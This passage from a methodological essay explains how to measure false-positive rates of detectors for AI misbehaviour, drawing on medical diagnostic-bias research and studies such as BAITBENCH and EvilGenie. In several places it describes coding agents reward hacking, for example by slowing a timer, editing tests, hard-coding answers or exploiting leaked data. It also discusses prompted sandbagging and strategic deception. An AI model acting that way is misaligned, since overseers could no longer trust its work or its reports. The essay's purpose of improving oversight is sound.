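0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%

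If the versions make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ ≈ 53%

On average, the best-scoring version will raise about 1.4 false alarms. The developer would pick it and report a false-positive rate of around 1%, although its true rate is 5% and it is no better than the other versions.

In practice the effect is usually smaller than this. Versions of the same prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of getting a low measured rate by luck. A larger gold set also reduces the effect. With 1,000 benign items, the best of the 20 independent versions would have a measured rate of just under 4%. But few developers count the versions they try, and someone who edits a prompt every working day will reach 20 in a month.

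Some differences between versions are real, and then choosing the best one makes sense. Ahmad and colleagues also tested prompts with a single example, using five different draws of the example. On the test data for one dataset, the share of answers that the judge accepted ranged from 53% to 71% across the draws. The shares on separate validation data were within two points of these, so luck with the items can't explain the spread. But testing only one draw can still lead someone to greatly overestimate the value of adding an example. The first draw raised the score by 16 points over a prompt with no example, while the average gain over the five draws was only 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

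Kochelka and colleagues chose Kimi as their judge partly because its agreement had held up on the 108 new sentences in their held-out sample, so the 0.711 is no longer strictly independent. The bias is probably tiny, since there were only five candidates and Kimi did not have the highest score. They preferred Kimi to Claude Opus 5 because it was cheaper. The sample would lose more of its value if they kept using it to choose between later versions.

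Choosing settings on a large control set can have almost no detectable effect on the measured error. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, studied watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a company adds to a model's text to recognise it later. A false positive here is ordinary text that the detector identifies as watermarked. An AI agent searched for good watermark settings in up to five rounds. After each round, it received measurements including the false-positive rate on 5,000 unwatermarked texts. The researchers then used the same 5,000 texts to calculate their published rates.

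The researchers call these rates "not an independent final audit" and say that an independent assessment would need fresh text. Yet the settings found by a search have rates close to their 1% target, from 0.88% to 1.14%. Two settings that the researchers took from earlier work, without any search, have rates of 0.94% and 1.06%. If the search had favoured settings that happened to have low error on these texts, their rates should be noticeably lower than the other two, but they aren't.

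There are good reasons for this. The set was large, the search tried few settings, and the researchers had calibrated the thresholds on a different 5,000 texts. The agent's main goal was to make watermarks easier to detect and harder to remove, and it only had to keep false positives below a limit. A developer who spends weeks reducing false alarms on 100 transcripts has none of these advantages.

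### Counting gold items in the totals

Gold items can distort a result even if nobody has tuned anything on them. Evaluators sometimes plant known cases among real transcripts to check that a detector is working. In other projects, the gold items come from the same logs that the finished pipeline later processes, so the detector finds them again. Unless someone marks and removes these items, they end up in the reported results.

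Suppose a detector flags 100 transcripts, 40 of which are planted examples of misbehaviour. Reviewers find misbehaviour in 30 of the other 60. In total, 70 of the 100 flags are correct, so precision is 70%. But precision is only 50% on the 60 transcripts that were not planted, which are the ones the evaluator wanted to know about.

Planted items can inflate recall in the same way. If the detector found 30 real cases and missed another 30, its recall on real cases is 50%. Including the 40 planted items, all of which it found, raises the measured recall to 70%.

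The false-positive rate is calculated from benign gold items alone, so planted misbehaviour doesn't affect it. If a developer tunes a detector on 200 benign items until it makes no errors on them, and it then makes five errors on 100 fresh ones, the fresh items give a rate of 5%. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 1.7% (5 out of 300).

Adding the other 200 items makes the estimate less accurate but also makes it look more precise. The pooled 95% interval is roughly 0.5% to 4%, which excludes the 5% measured on fresh items. The interval for the fresh items alone is much wider, from about 1.6% to 11%.

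Tuning and held-out items are easy to mix by accident. Granqvist and colleagues note that adding examples reduced their judge's tendency to grade completeness too strictly, from seven disagreements to five. The averages they give match a count over all 30 answers, including the 20 they drew the examples from. Kochelka and colleagues also combine their two samples when comparing Kimi's scores with human scores. This probably did little harm, because Kimi agreed with people equally well on both. For DeepSeek, combining the samples would have given 53.7% exact agreement and hidden most of the drop to 48.1%.

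### Published gold sets as training data

Developers train language models on internet text, which may include published gold sets. A model trained on a transcript and its label could reproduce the label from memory when it later serves as a detector. Its measured false-positive rate would then be too low and its measured recall too high, and the owner of the gold set might never find out.

It is hard to say how much this matters. A model may not learn to link a transcript to a label stored in a separate file, and it can see a transcript during training without memorising it. A published description of what counts as cheating could also make the model better at spotting cheating in general, which would be a real improvement.

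Evaluators in related settings take this risk seriously. CAISI warns that official solutions to benchmark tasks could end up in training data, and suggests that developers might share them only on request. Ahmad and colleagues used an April 2024 version of their video model because a later training collection for that model family included one of their two datasets.

The simplest precaution is to use a model released before the gold set was published, but this rules out the newest models, which developers are most likely to want as detectors. Another option is to keep some items private, as METR does with part of MALT, and compare the detector's error rates on the private and public items. A much higher error rate on the private items would suggest memorisation, although those items may also be harder.

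### Cross-validation

A developer with only 100 benign gold items could tune and test on the same set by using cross-validation, the best-known method for doing this. The developer divides the items into, say, five groups of 20, builds the detector using four of the groups, and counts its errors on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each group has served once as the test, then adds up the errors.

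Cross-validation works for the 20 prompts above, as long as the developer chooses among them again in each round. In each round, the developer picks the prompt with the fewest false alarms on 80 items and tests it on the other 20 items. Those 20 items had no influence on the choice, so the chosen prompt will raise one false alarm on them on average. Over five rounds, this averages five false alarms in 100 items, which is the correct rate of 5%.

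A common mistake is to choose the prompt once, using all five groups, instead of choosing again each time a group is held out. The developer calculates each prompt's error rate in each group, averages the rates, picks the prompt with the lowest average and reports that average. Because the groups are equal in size, the average equals the error rate on all 100 items, so the result is exactly as biased as it would have been without groups.

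To get an unbiased result, the developer has to start over in every round and repeat each decision that depends on the items, including the choice of model, wording, examples and threshold. The five rounds may then produce five different detectors. Cross-validation measures how well the procedure works when it has 80 items to learn from. The developer builds the final detector using all 100 items and doesn't test it separately, but it will usually be about as good as the detectors from the five rounds, or slightly better.

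Repeating the tuning and testing on different splits of the gold items is practical if a program does the tuning. Granqvist and colleagues used software to add the examples, so they could have split their 30 answers into three groups of ten and run the whole process three times, including the choice between the four models. Each answer would have been a test item once, giving 120 grades to compare instead of 40 with little extra work.

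Cross-validation rarely works when a person does the tuning, because the test items in the second round are transcripts that the developer read and wrote rules about in the first. Five developers could each tune a prompt on a different set of 80 items without talking to one another, but this would take five times the work, and they would still have to start from a prompt written without the gold items in mind. After a review loop like CAISI's, it is usually too late to write such a prompt, because the definition of cheating itself came from reading those transcripts.

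### The reusable holdout

Cross-validation requires the developer to plan all the tuning in advance, but in practice people look at a result, think of a change, and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) introduces a method for this situation called the reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but never sees the holdout set. Instead, an algorithm answers the analyst's questions about the holdout.

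In outline, the analyst submits a detector and asks for its error rate. The algorithm calculates the rate on the training set and the holdout set. If the two rates are close, it returns the training rate, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they are far apart, the detector has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout rate with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the cut-off that decides what counts as close.

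The analyst therefore learns very little about individual holdout items, and overfitting to those items requires information about them. One of the paper's proofs formalizes this by showing that everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits in a short description. The description stays short because most answers only confirm what the training set already showed, so they add almost nothing to it.

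The protection eventually runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the number of "bad" hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Here, a bad hypothesis is a detector that looks better on the training set than it is. Blum and Hardt developed a related method for keeping leaderboards accurate in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses this method alongside the general theory.

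People who tune prompts by hand seldom meet the conditions for these guarantees. The main condition is that the analyst has no access to the holdout except through the algorithm. A developer who wants to know why the detector flagged a harmless transcript opens the transcript and reads it. Reading it helps the developer improve the prompt, but it also reveals far more than an error rate does. Nobody can calculate how much the developer has learned this way, so the proofs no longer apply.

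Gold sets are also too small for noisy answers to be useful. The noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any one item. On a set of 100 benign items, each item changes the false-positive rate by one percentage point, so the noise must be at least about that large. An evaluator could not use such answers to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

A developer could still borrow part of the idea. *The Generic Holdout* describes a procedure that answers only yes or no. A colleague could do something similar informally by keeping a set of labelled items private, running each new version of the detector on them, and revealing only whether it passed. This reveals much less than handing over the transcripts, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing by luck. If passing means at most one false alarm on 100 benign items, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% has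 a 3.7% chance of passing on any one attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 53%, the same as for the 20 prompts. The colleague would have to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as they accumulate.

Cross-validation and the reusable holdout also rely on the gold labels being correct. If reviewers changed some labels after seeing that the detector's output differed from those labels, both methods would give too low an error rate, and neither would reveal the problem.

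## How the detector can shape the gold labels

Comparing a detector with human labels reveals the detector's errors only if people would have given the same labels without it. Often they would not, because the detector may have been used to choose the transcripts they read, they may have seen its verdict while reading, or they may have rechecked only the labels that differed from its verdicts.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often test new diagnostic methods against an imperfect answer key. They call the method being tested the index test and the answer key the reference standard. They report sensitivity (recall) and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

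### When the detector picks the transcripts

Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a man's blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold. Researchers therefore know the true condition of many men with high readings but few with low ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this example to explain verification bias, often called partial verification bias. Leaving out the people nobody checked makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. The unchecked men include those whose cancer the test missed and most of the healthy men it correctly passed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

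When reviewers read mainly the transcripts a detector flags, they rarely see its misses, so its recall looks too high. They also skip most of the benign transcripts it correctly passed, so its false-positive rate looks too high. The validation set described earlier had this bias because half of its transcripts were flagged, and it gave a false-positive rate of 33% instead of 1%.

An evaluator can correct for this by weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their true shares of all transcripts. Similar corrections for medical tests work badly when researchers have found only a few missed cases, but for detectors this is mainly a problem for estimating recall. If misbehaviour is rare, almost every unflagged transcript is benign, so an evaluator who reads every flagged transcript can estimate the false-positive rate fairly well without finding any misbehaviour that the detector missed.

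The bias can also favour the detector. If a developer collects benign gold items by taking transcripts that the detector did not flag, the detector's false-positive rate on these items is 0%, however bad the detector is. A new version of the detector will probably also get a rate that is too low, because it will share many of the old version's mistakes.

Ravikumar (2026) ran into a subtler form of this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which measures how often language models recommend films, toys or businesses that are not in a given catalogue. An automated matcher looks for each recommended title in the catalogue and counts any title without a match as a hallucination. To check the matcher, an annotator looked at several catalogue entries for each title and marked the one, if any, that was the same item.

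In an early round, the annotator saw the entries that the matcher under test had found. When the matcher missed the right entry, the annotator didn't see it either and agreed that the item was missing. As a result, the matcher's measured recall for real items was 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. This is equivalent to a false-positive rate of 0% for a hallucination detector.

Ravikumar discarded the labels and built a separate search to supply the entries. On the new labels, the matcher Ravikumar finally adopted, a prompted language model, reported 16 of 129 real items (12%) as missing. Even these labels are not fully independent, because part of the new search compares text the same way some of the matchers do.

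### When annotators see the verdict

A radiologist who knows that a patient's first test was positive may search the second scan harder for signs of disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias. In a related problem, incorporation bias, the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study that asks whether a hand x-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The surgeons look at the x-ray when deciding whether to operate, so the x-ray influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and its accuracy looks too high.

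A detector's written explanation can influence people who review AI transcripts. A reviewer who has just read that the agent "mocked the timer" will read the code with that idea in mind. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 benign runs, and its explanations persuade the reviewer to accept 10 of those flags. The measured false-positive rate falls from 5% to 4.0% (40 of 990), and the 10 accepted flags count as correct detections.

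Ravikumar's labelling form showed the verdict of the language model under test. To check whether this had influenced the labels, Ravikumar had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 56 of them got the same label. But the relabelling form also showed partly different catalogue entries, and all three changed labels involved those entries. The check also had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes only that the two sets of labels agree closely, not that the displayed verdict had no effect.

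Hiding the detector's verdict can also lead to wrong gold labels. In a transcript of several thousand lines, a reviewer may miss the one command that matters, which the detector might have pointed out. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a study of bowel scans, had the same problem. Showing the scans to its expert panel could make the scans look too accurate, while hiding them could lead the panel to wrong diagnoses.

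They describe a compromise in which the panel first forms an opinion without the scans, then sees them and makes a final decision. They considered this impractical for a study of their size, but it should be manageable for a few hundred transcripts. Reviewers would save a first label, read the detector's explanation, and save a second label if they changed their minds. The first labels give an error rate free of the detector's influence, and the changes show where its explanation altered a reviewer's judgment.

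### When people re-examine only the disagreements

Rechecking the items on which the detector and the annotator disagree is what medical researchers call discrepant or discrepancy analysis. They run a third test, the "resolver", on the samples where the first two disagree, and use its result to decide between them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates.

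Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, criticised the use of discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA-based chlamydia tests. The method makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high, and Hadgu found that it does so even with a perfect resolver. Some researchers replied that the bias in specificity was small and that the usual comparison with laboratory cultures was typically worse. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this and called the method "unscientific".

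To see how the bias arises, suppose that in a set of 1,000 benign runs, the detector wrongly flags 50 and the annotator independently mislabels 20 as misbehaviour. On average, one run will have both errors.

| | Annotator: benign | Annotator: misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 49 | 1 |
| Detector does not flag | 931 | 19 |

The detector flags 49 of the 980 runs that the annotator labelled benign. This is 5.0%, which matches its true false-positive rate. A reviewer then re-examines the 68 runs on which the detector and the annotator disagree. The reviewer corrects all 19 of the annotator's mistakes among these runs but wrongly accepts 15 of the 49 flags as correct. This leaves 34 false alarms among 984 runs labelled benign, so the measured rate drops to about 3.5%, although the detector has not changed. Nobody re-examines the one run that both the annotator and the detector got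 wrong, so it still counts as a correct detection.

For a yes-or-no label, re-examining only the items where the detector and the annotator disagree can never worsen the detector's measured false-positive rate or recall. Each disputed item either remains a false alarm or a miss, or is relabelled to match the detector. Further detector errors could be found only among the items where the two agree, and nobody re-examines those.

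With a perfect reviewer, the measured rate in this example would be 4.9% (49 of 999), so the remaining bias is tiny. The bias grows if the detector and the annotator tend to make the same mistakes. With 10 shared errors instead of one, the measured rate would be 4.0% even with a perfect reviewer. Shared errors are likely when both read the same transcript, since a misleading code comment can fool a person as well as a model.

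Some medical researchers now investigate disagreements between tests without changing the score. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test found a virus or other target in 33 newly collected samples where the comparison test found none. A third test detected the target in 16 of them. Reclassifying these 16 would have cut the apparent false positives by almost half, but the researchers kept the original figures because they had run the third test only on disputed samples. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also kept its original figures. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* still followed the older practice. For four viruses, it retested only disputed samples and used the majority result of three tests as the new answer key.

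AI researchers re-examine disagreements too. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked language models for code that nobody can write, such as code using a package that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. The researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, which is good practice. They then re-examined every disagreement and settled on a final label for each.

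The judge agrees with the final labels on 94% of responses. Because the researchers reopened only disagreements, its agreement with their original blind labels was at most 94%. Measured against the final labels, the judge wrongly flags a hallucination in 5 of 93 responses, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. The rate against the blind labels would be a better measure of the judge, and was probably at least as high.

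Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) made more careful claims in *BAITBENCH*. They gave AI agents data-analysis tasks containing a planted shortcut, which raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking. People labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts, but the researchers had chosen difficult runs, especially ones on which the judges disagreed.

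Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 runs where everyone reached a verdict. Prasad and colleagues call this sample a "targeted disagreement-audit" and not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The judges are probably right more than 76% of the time over all 1,258 runs, because most runs are easier than these. The sample is still informative about shared errors, because the two judges agreed on 23 of the 25 runs and the human label contradicted them on five of those. Rechecking only the runs on which the judges disagreed would have missed all five.

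### When reviewers can't decide

Some transcripts remain unclear after careful reading, and evaluators often leave them out. Ravikumar dropped 4 of 205 items for this reason. Prasad and colleagues excluded 6 of their 31 labelled runs because either the person or one of the judges had answered "unclear". In the second case, an "unclear" answer from the detector can remove an item from the detector's own test.

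Detectors often make mistakes on the same items that people find hardest to label. Suppose 200 runs are all benign, but reviewers can't decide about 20 of them. The detector flags 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 180. Its false-positive rate across all 200 runs is 5%, but dropping the undecided runs lowers the measured rate to 1.1%.

Forcing reviewers to answer yes or no doesn't solve the problem. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, showed by simulation how forced decisions by expert panels can bias a test's measured accuracy. A safer approach is to keep the undecided items and calculate the false-positive rate for every possible way of labelling them. In the example, the rate is lowest, at 1.0% (2 of 192), if the 8 flagged runs are misbehaviour and the other 12 are benign. It is highest, at 5.3% (10 of 188), in the reverse case.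 Reporting this range shows readers how much the rate depends on the 20 undecided runs.

Dropping even a few items can matter if they come from a small group. Two of Ravikumar's four undecided items were recommended films that might not have been in the catalogue. Dropping them left only three labelled examples of missing films. When Ravikumar used these three to correct the hallucination rates for the matcher's errors, the corrected rates for three of the four models were negative.

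### Some "false alarms" are correct

Evaluators who never change a label avoid the bias of discrepant analysis, but they also keep wrong labels in the cases where the detector is right, as it sometimes is. These labels can make the measured false-positive rate too high, as the calculation for MALT's unreviewed runs showed.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found several such cases in a test of language models as auditors of scientific work. Dong built 74 supposedly clean reports from programs that had passed their tests, and the auditor flagged 12 of them, or 16%. Models examined each flag and judged that 8 correctly identified defects Dong had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The other 4 were mistakes, most of them based on wrong calculations. Dong warns that without such checks, a false-positive rate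 can reflect the evaluator's mistakes as well as the auditor's.

If the 8 defective reports no longer count as clean, the rate falls to 4 of 66, or 6%. This estimate is probably closer to the truth, but like any discrepant analysis, it relies on rechecking only the cases where the detector and the label disagree. Dong's procedure called for reading the flags on clean reports, so some of the 62 reports that the auditor passed may have the same defects. No human took part in the rating either.

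Dong's test on scientific code shows how much a "benign" label can depend on the wording of the task. The auditor read each program eight times and flagged 68.7% of the correct ones at least once. In some cases it objected, correctly, that the program solved only one step of the larger problem Dong had described as the task. After Dong rewrote the description to make that single step the task, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the same programs.

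*Refusing the Impossible* has a similar ambiguity. Most of the disagreements it describes involve responses that used a real package but invented one of its functions, which is a hallucination by the paper's own definition. If some of the judge's five remaining false alarms are of this kind, the judge may have been right about them.

Disputed gold labels are not wrong often enough to justify automatically replacing them with the models' answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 questions from cybersecurity benchmarks on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and found the official answer right in 653 cases (65.4%). Switching every disputed label to the models' answer would have created almost three errors for each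 one it fixed. Berriche and colleagues also caution that 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole, because they checked only disputed questions.

When the detector and the gold label disagree, nobody can tell which is right without checking. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted errors in academic papers and asked a model to find them. In one paper, the model reported six errors, none of them planted. No expert reviewed the paper, so the six could be inventions or real mistakes in the original. The study cites earlier work in which most unplanted errors reported by models turned out to be genuine.

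### Rechecking a sample of agreements

Evaluators can correct wrong labels without favouring the detector if they also re-examine a random sample of the items on which the detector and the annotator agreed. They can then estimate the total number of shared errors.

In the example with 10 shared errors, suppose the gold set also contains 100 misbehaving runs that both the detector and the annotator identified. The detector and annotator now agree on 110 flagged runs. If a reviewer rereads a random 55 of them, about 5 will turn out to be benign, which suggests about 10 in total. Adding these to the 40 disputed false alarms gives 50 false alarms among 1,000 benign runs, the correct false-positive rate of 5%.

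Errors among the agreed flags matter most for the false-positive rate, because each one is a false alarm that goes uncounted. Errors among the agreed passes are misses, which affect recall but hardly change the false-positive rate when misbehaviour is rare. An evaluator who has little time and cares mainly about false alarms should therefore reread a larger share of the agreed flags than of the agreed passes.

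Mixing in agreements also helps keep the detector's verdict from the reviewer. Even if the form hides the verdict, a reviewer who receives only disputed items can work it out from the original label. If the set includes agreements and the form hides both the verdict and the original label, the reviewer has to judge each transcript on its content. The evaluator should also keep the original labels and report the error rate before and after the changes, so that readers can see how much the review affected it.

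### Whether deception has reliable labels

These methods assume that a careful reviewer could work out the right label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this may not be possible for deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a reviewer has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

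A false statement can come from a simple habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers can also train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

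Role-play causes a different problem. One item in MASK, a test of honesty, tells the model that it is a secret service agent covering up a security incident. When the president asks whether the documents are safe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are, in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. If the model treats the prompt as a request for fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

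A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the model may have accepted the claim, in which case calling itself Qwen would be a mistake rather than a lie.

These ambiguities make it unclear what a false-positive rate for deception would measure. Flagging the secret service answer is a false positive only if role-play doesn't count as deception. Independent reviewers might all choose the same label because they share an assumption about role-play. METR's prompted sandbagging runs raise a similar question, since a model told to underperform may differ from one that decides to do so for its own ends.

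Smith and colleagues consider using a model's written reasoning to supply the labels. If the reasoning includes a clear plan to mislead the user, the label is usually unambiguous. They accept this as a useful method for current models, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. If a detector correctly caught unwritten deception, those detections would be counted as false alarms. A detector that reads the same reasoning would have an advantage, because it would see the evidence that determined the label.

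Researchers can make small changes to a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour depends on what its audience believes. But each kind of case needs a separate investigation, which takes much more work than reading a transcript.

### Labels for visible acts

The argument is much weaker for behaviour that reviewers can identify without knowing what the model believed. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy (flattering or excessive agreement with users) from their argument, partly because researchers can measure it from behaviour. In the METR run where an agent replaced the clock with a slower one, reviewers can see the replacement in the code. They need to know what the task allowed, but not whether the agent meant to cheat.

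*BAITBENCH* suggests that labels for reward hacking can be fairly consistent when the act is clear. In one of its tasks, an agent can look up the answers for users or devices that appear in both the training and test data. In another, it can copy the answers from near-identical rows. The judges' instructions count a submission that relies on such a shortcut as reward hacking, whether or not the agent used it deliberately. The two judges agreed on 97% of runs in the first task and 98% in the second.

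The two judges agreed less on a third task, in which the correct answers were coin flips. An honest method should score about 50%, but an agent can do better on the public test by trying many methods and keeping the luckiest. One judge called 11.7% of these runs reward hacking and the other 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different ideas of how far above 50% a score can get by chance. A written cut-off could resolve this, but no cut-off would let a reviewer determine whether Gemini believed it was Qwen.

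High agreement between two models does not prove their labels are correct, as the five shared errors in the human sample show. The hidden test offers further evidence for the labels. On the first two tasks, the runs labelled as reward hacking typically did far worse on hidden data than on public data, while the other runs did about equally well on both. But the judges had seen the hidden scores before giving their verdicts, so the researchers treat this as a consistency check, not independent validation.

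A developer who wants to flag only deliberate cheating faces the same difficulties as with deception. Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had called reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness of a problem in 16 of its 34 runs, but an agent can know about a shortcut without mentioning it. Reviewers should therefore label the act and the apparent intent separately, since they can be confident about what an agent did while unsure whether it meant to cheat.

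The gold labels also have to record the same thing the detector claims to detect. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* makes this point about software that reads dental x-rays. An expert's reading of the same x-ray is a suitable answer key if the software claims only to find dark areas on the image, but not if it claims to detect the disease that can cause them. Similarly, reviewers can reliably label whether an AI system's statement contradicts a fact in its instructions. Testing a detector against those labels gives its false-positive rate for contradictions, which its developer should not present as its rate for deception.

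## Which benign items were tested, and how many

The measured false-positive rate can be wrong for the logs a developer cares about if the benign items are of the wrong kinds or there are too few of them. This can happen even when the gold items played no part in building the detector, the reviewers labelled them without seeing its verdicts, and the labels record visible acts.

### One detector, two rates

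A false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of benign behaviour. Suppose a detector for coding agents processes two kinds of benign run. In ordinary runs, the agent edits only its own code, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them. In test-repair runs, the user has asked the agent to fix broken tests, so it edits the test files with permission. These look more like cheating, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. The overall rate is

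false-positive rate = (share of ordinary runs × 0.5%) + (share of test-repair runs × 20%)

| Test-repair runs, as a share of benign runs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 8.3% |

If the first row describes the gold set and the last describes a team that mostly maintains old software, the same detector with the same instructions will raise about twelve times as many false alarms per benign run for the team as it does on the gold set.

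Hand-picked benign items tend to be easy to classify because people choose obviously harmless runs and drop debatable ones. METR's detectors produced more false positives when METR added runs with some other label, such as giving up early, to its benign runs.

A developer who knows the false-positive rate for each kind of run in the gold set can recalculate the average for any mix of those kinds, but not for a mix that includes others.

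### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who pointed out that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if either the people with the disease or the people without it are too narrow a group. False positives often come from conditions that resemble the target disease. For example, doctors use a protein called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure can also raise its level. A study that compares heart failure patients with healthy volunteers would miss these false positives because none of the volunteers has kidney failure.

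Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In one study, the uninfected patients come from an orthopaedic clinic and the false-positive rate is 3%. In another, which tests a general population, the false-positive rate is 8% and recall is lower. If 10% of a doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time based on the first study's results and 50% based on the second's.

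*The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* (Leeflang, Ang and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies of blood tests for Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. It groups the studies by how researchers recruited the people without the disease. These are the results for studies that did not separate the forms of Lyme disease.

| People without Lyme disease | Studies | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
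|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 13 | 4% | 1% to 9% |
| People with illnesses that can confuse the test | 12 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Patients suspected of having Lyme disease | 5 | 23% | 7% to 54% |

Recall was similar in all three groups, at 73%, 81% and 77%. Doctors use the test on patients like those in the last row, where the false-positive rate was almost six times the rate in healthy people.

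The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The rows come from different studies that used different tests, the intervals are wide, and none of the studies in the review had a low risk of bias in every respect. The rate also doesn't always rise. For a more specialised test, which compares antibodies in the blood and the spinal fluid, it was 6% in people with confusable illnesses and 4% in suspected patients.

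This difference affects how far doctors can trust a positive result. Leeflang and colleagues consider a test with 80% recall, used on suspected patients of whom 10% have the disease. They calculate that with a 20% false-positive rate, only 31% of positive results are correct. With the 5% rate typical of studies in healthy people, 64% would be correct.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the people without the disease in studies that recruit patients and controls separately as the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated tests' performance about threefold. That figure covers overall performance, not just false positives. The article adds that the design can also inflate the measured performance of AI systems that read scans, because it leaves out conditions that look like the disease.

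In most gold sets for misbehaviour detectors, the misbehaving and benign runs are collected in different ways. The benign runs often give little reason for suspicion, so they resemble the healthy volunteers in a study of a medical test more than the patients suspected of having the disease.

The bias can also make a detector look worse than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test usually has a lower false-positive rate in a low-risk population than in the high-risk one researchers developed it for. If half of a gold set is test-repair runs, chosen because they are difficult, the detector above will have a measured false-positive rate of 10.3%, compared with 0.7% on logs where such runs are 1% of the benign ones. A set of difficult items is useful for finding a detector's faults, but the false-positive rate measured on it is not the rate in ordinary use.

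### Contest problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found a very low false-positive rate on fairly simple material. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could easily cheat by copying answers from the test file or editing the tests. Several language models then judged 308 submissions from two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judges read only the problem and the agent's final program, and classified each program as a reward hack, a heuristic (a shortcut that may pass the tests without solving the whole problem) or a legitimate attempt.

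On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known reward hacks and raised one false alarm. It called a legitimate solution a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. The two agents made about 285 benign submissions on these problems, so the false-positive rate is about 0.35%. Gabor and colleagues assumed that the unflagged submissions they didn't read were benign, but this hardly affects the rate because cheating is so rare.

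The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents hard-coded answers in 7 of the 18 submissions on these problems. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 2 of the other 11, or 18%. With so few submissions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The researchers also say there is a reasonable case for nearly all of GPT-5's disputed verdicts on these problems. Even so, the overall rate of 1% that they report depends on what share of the benign submissions came from problems with faulty tests. If the share had been half, and the rate for each kind of problem had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 9%.

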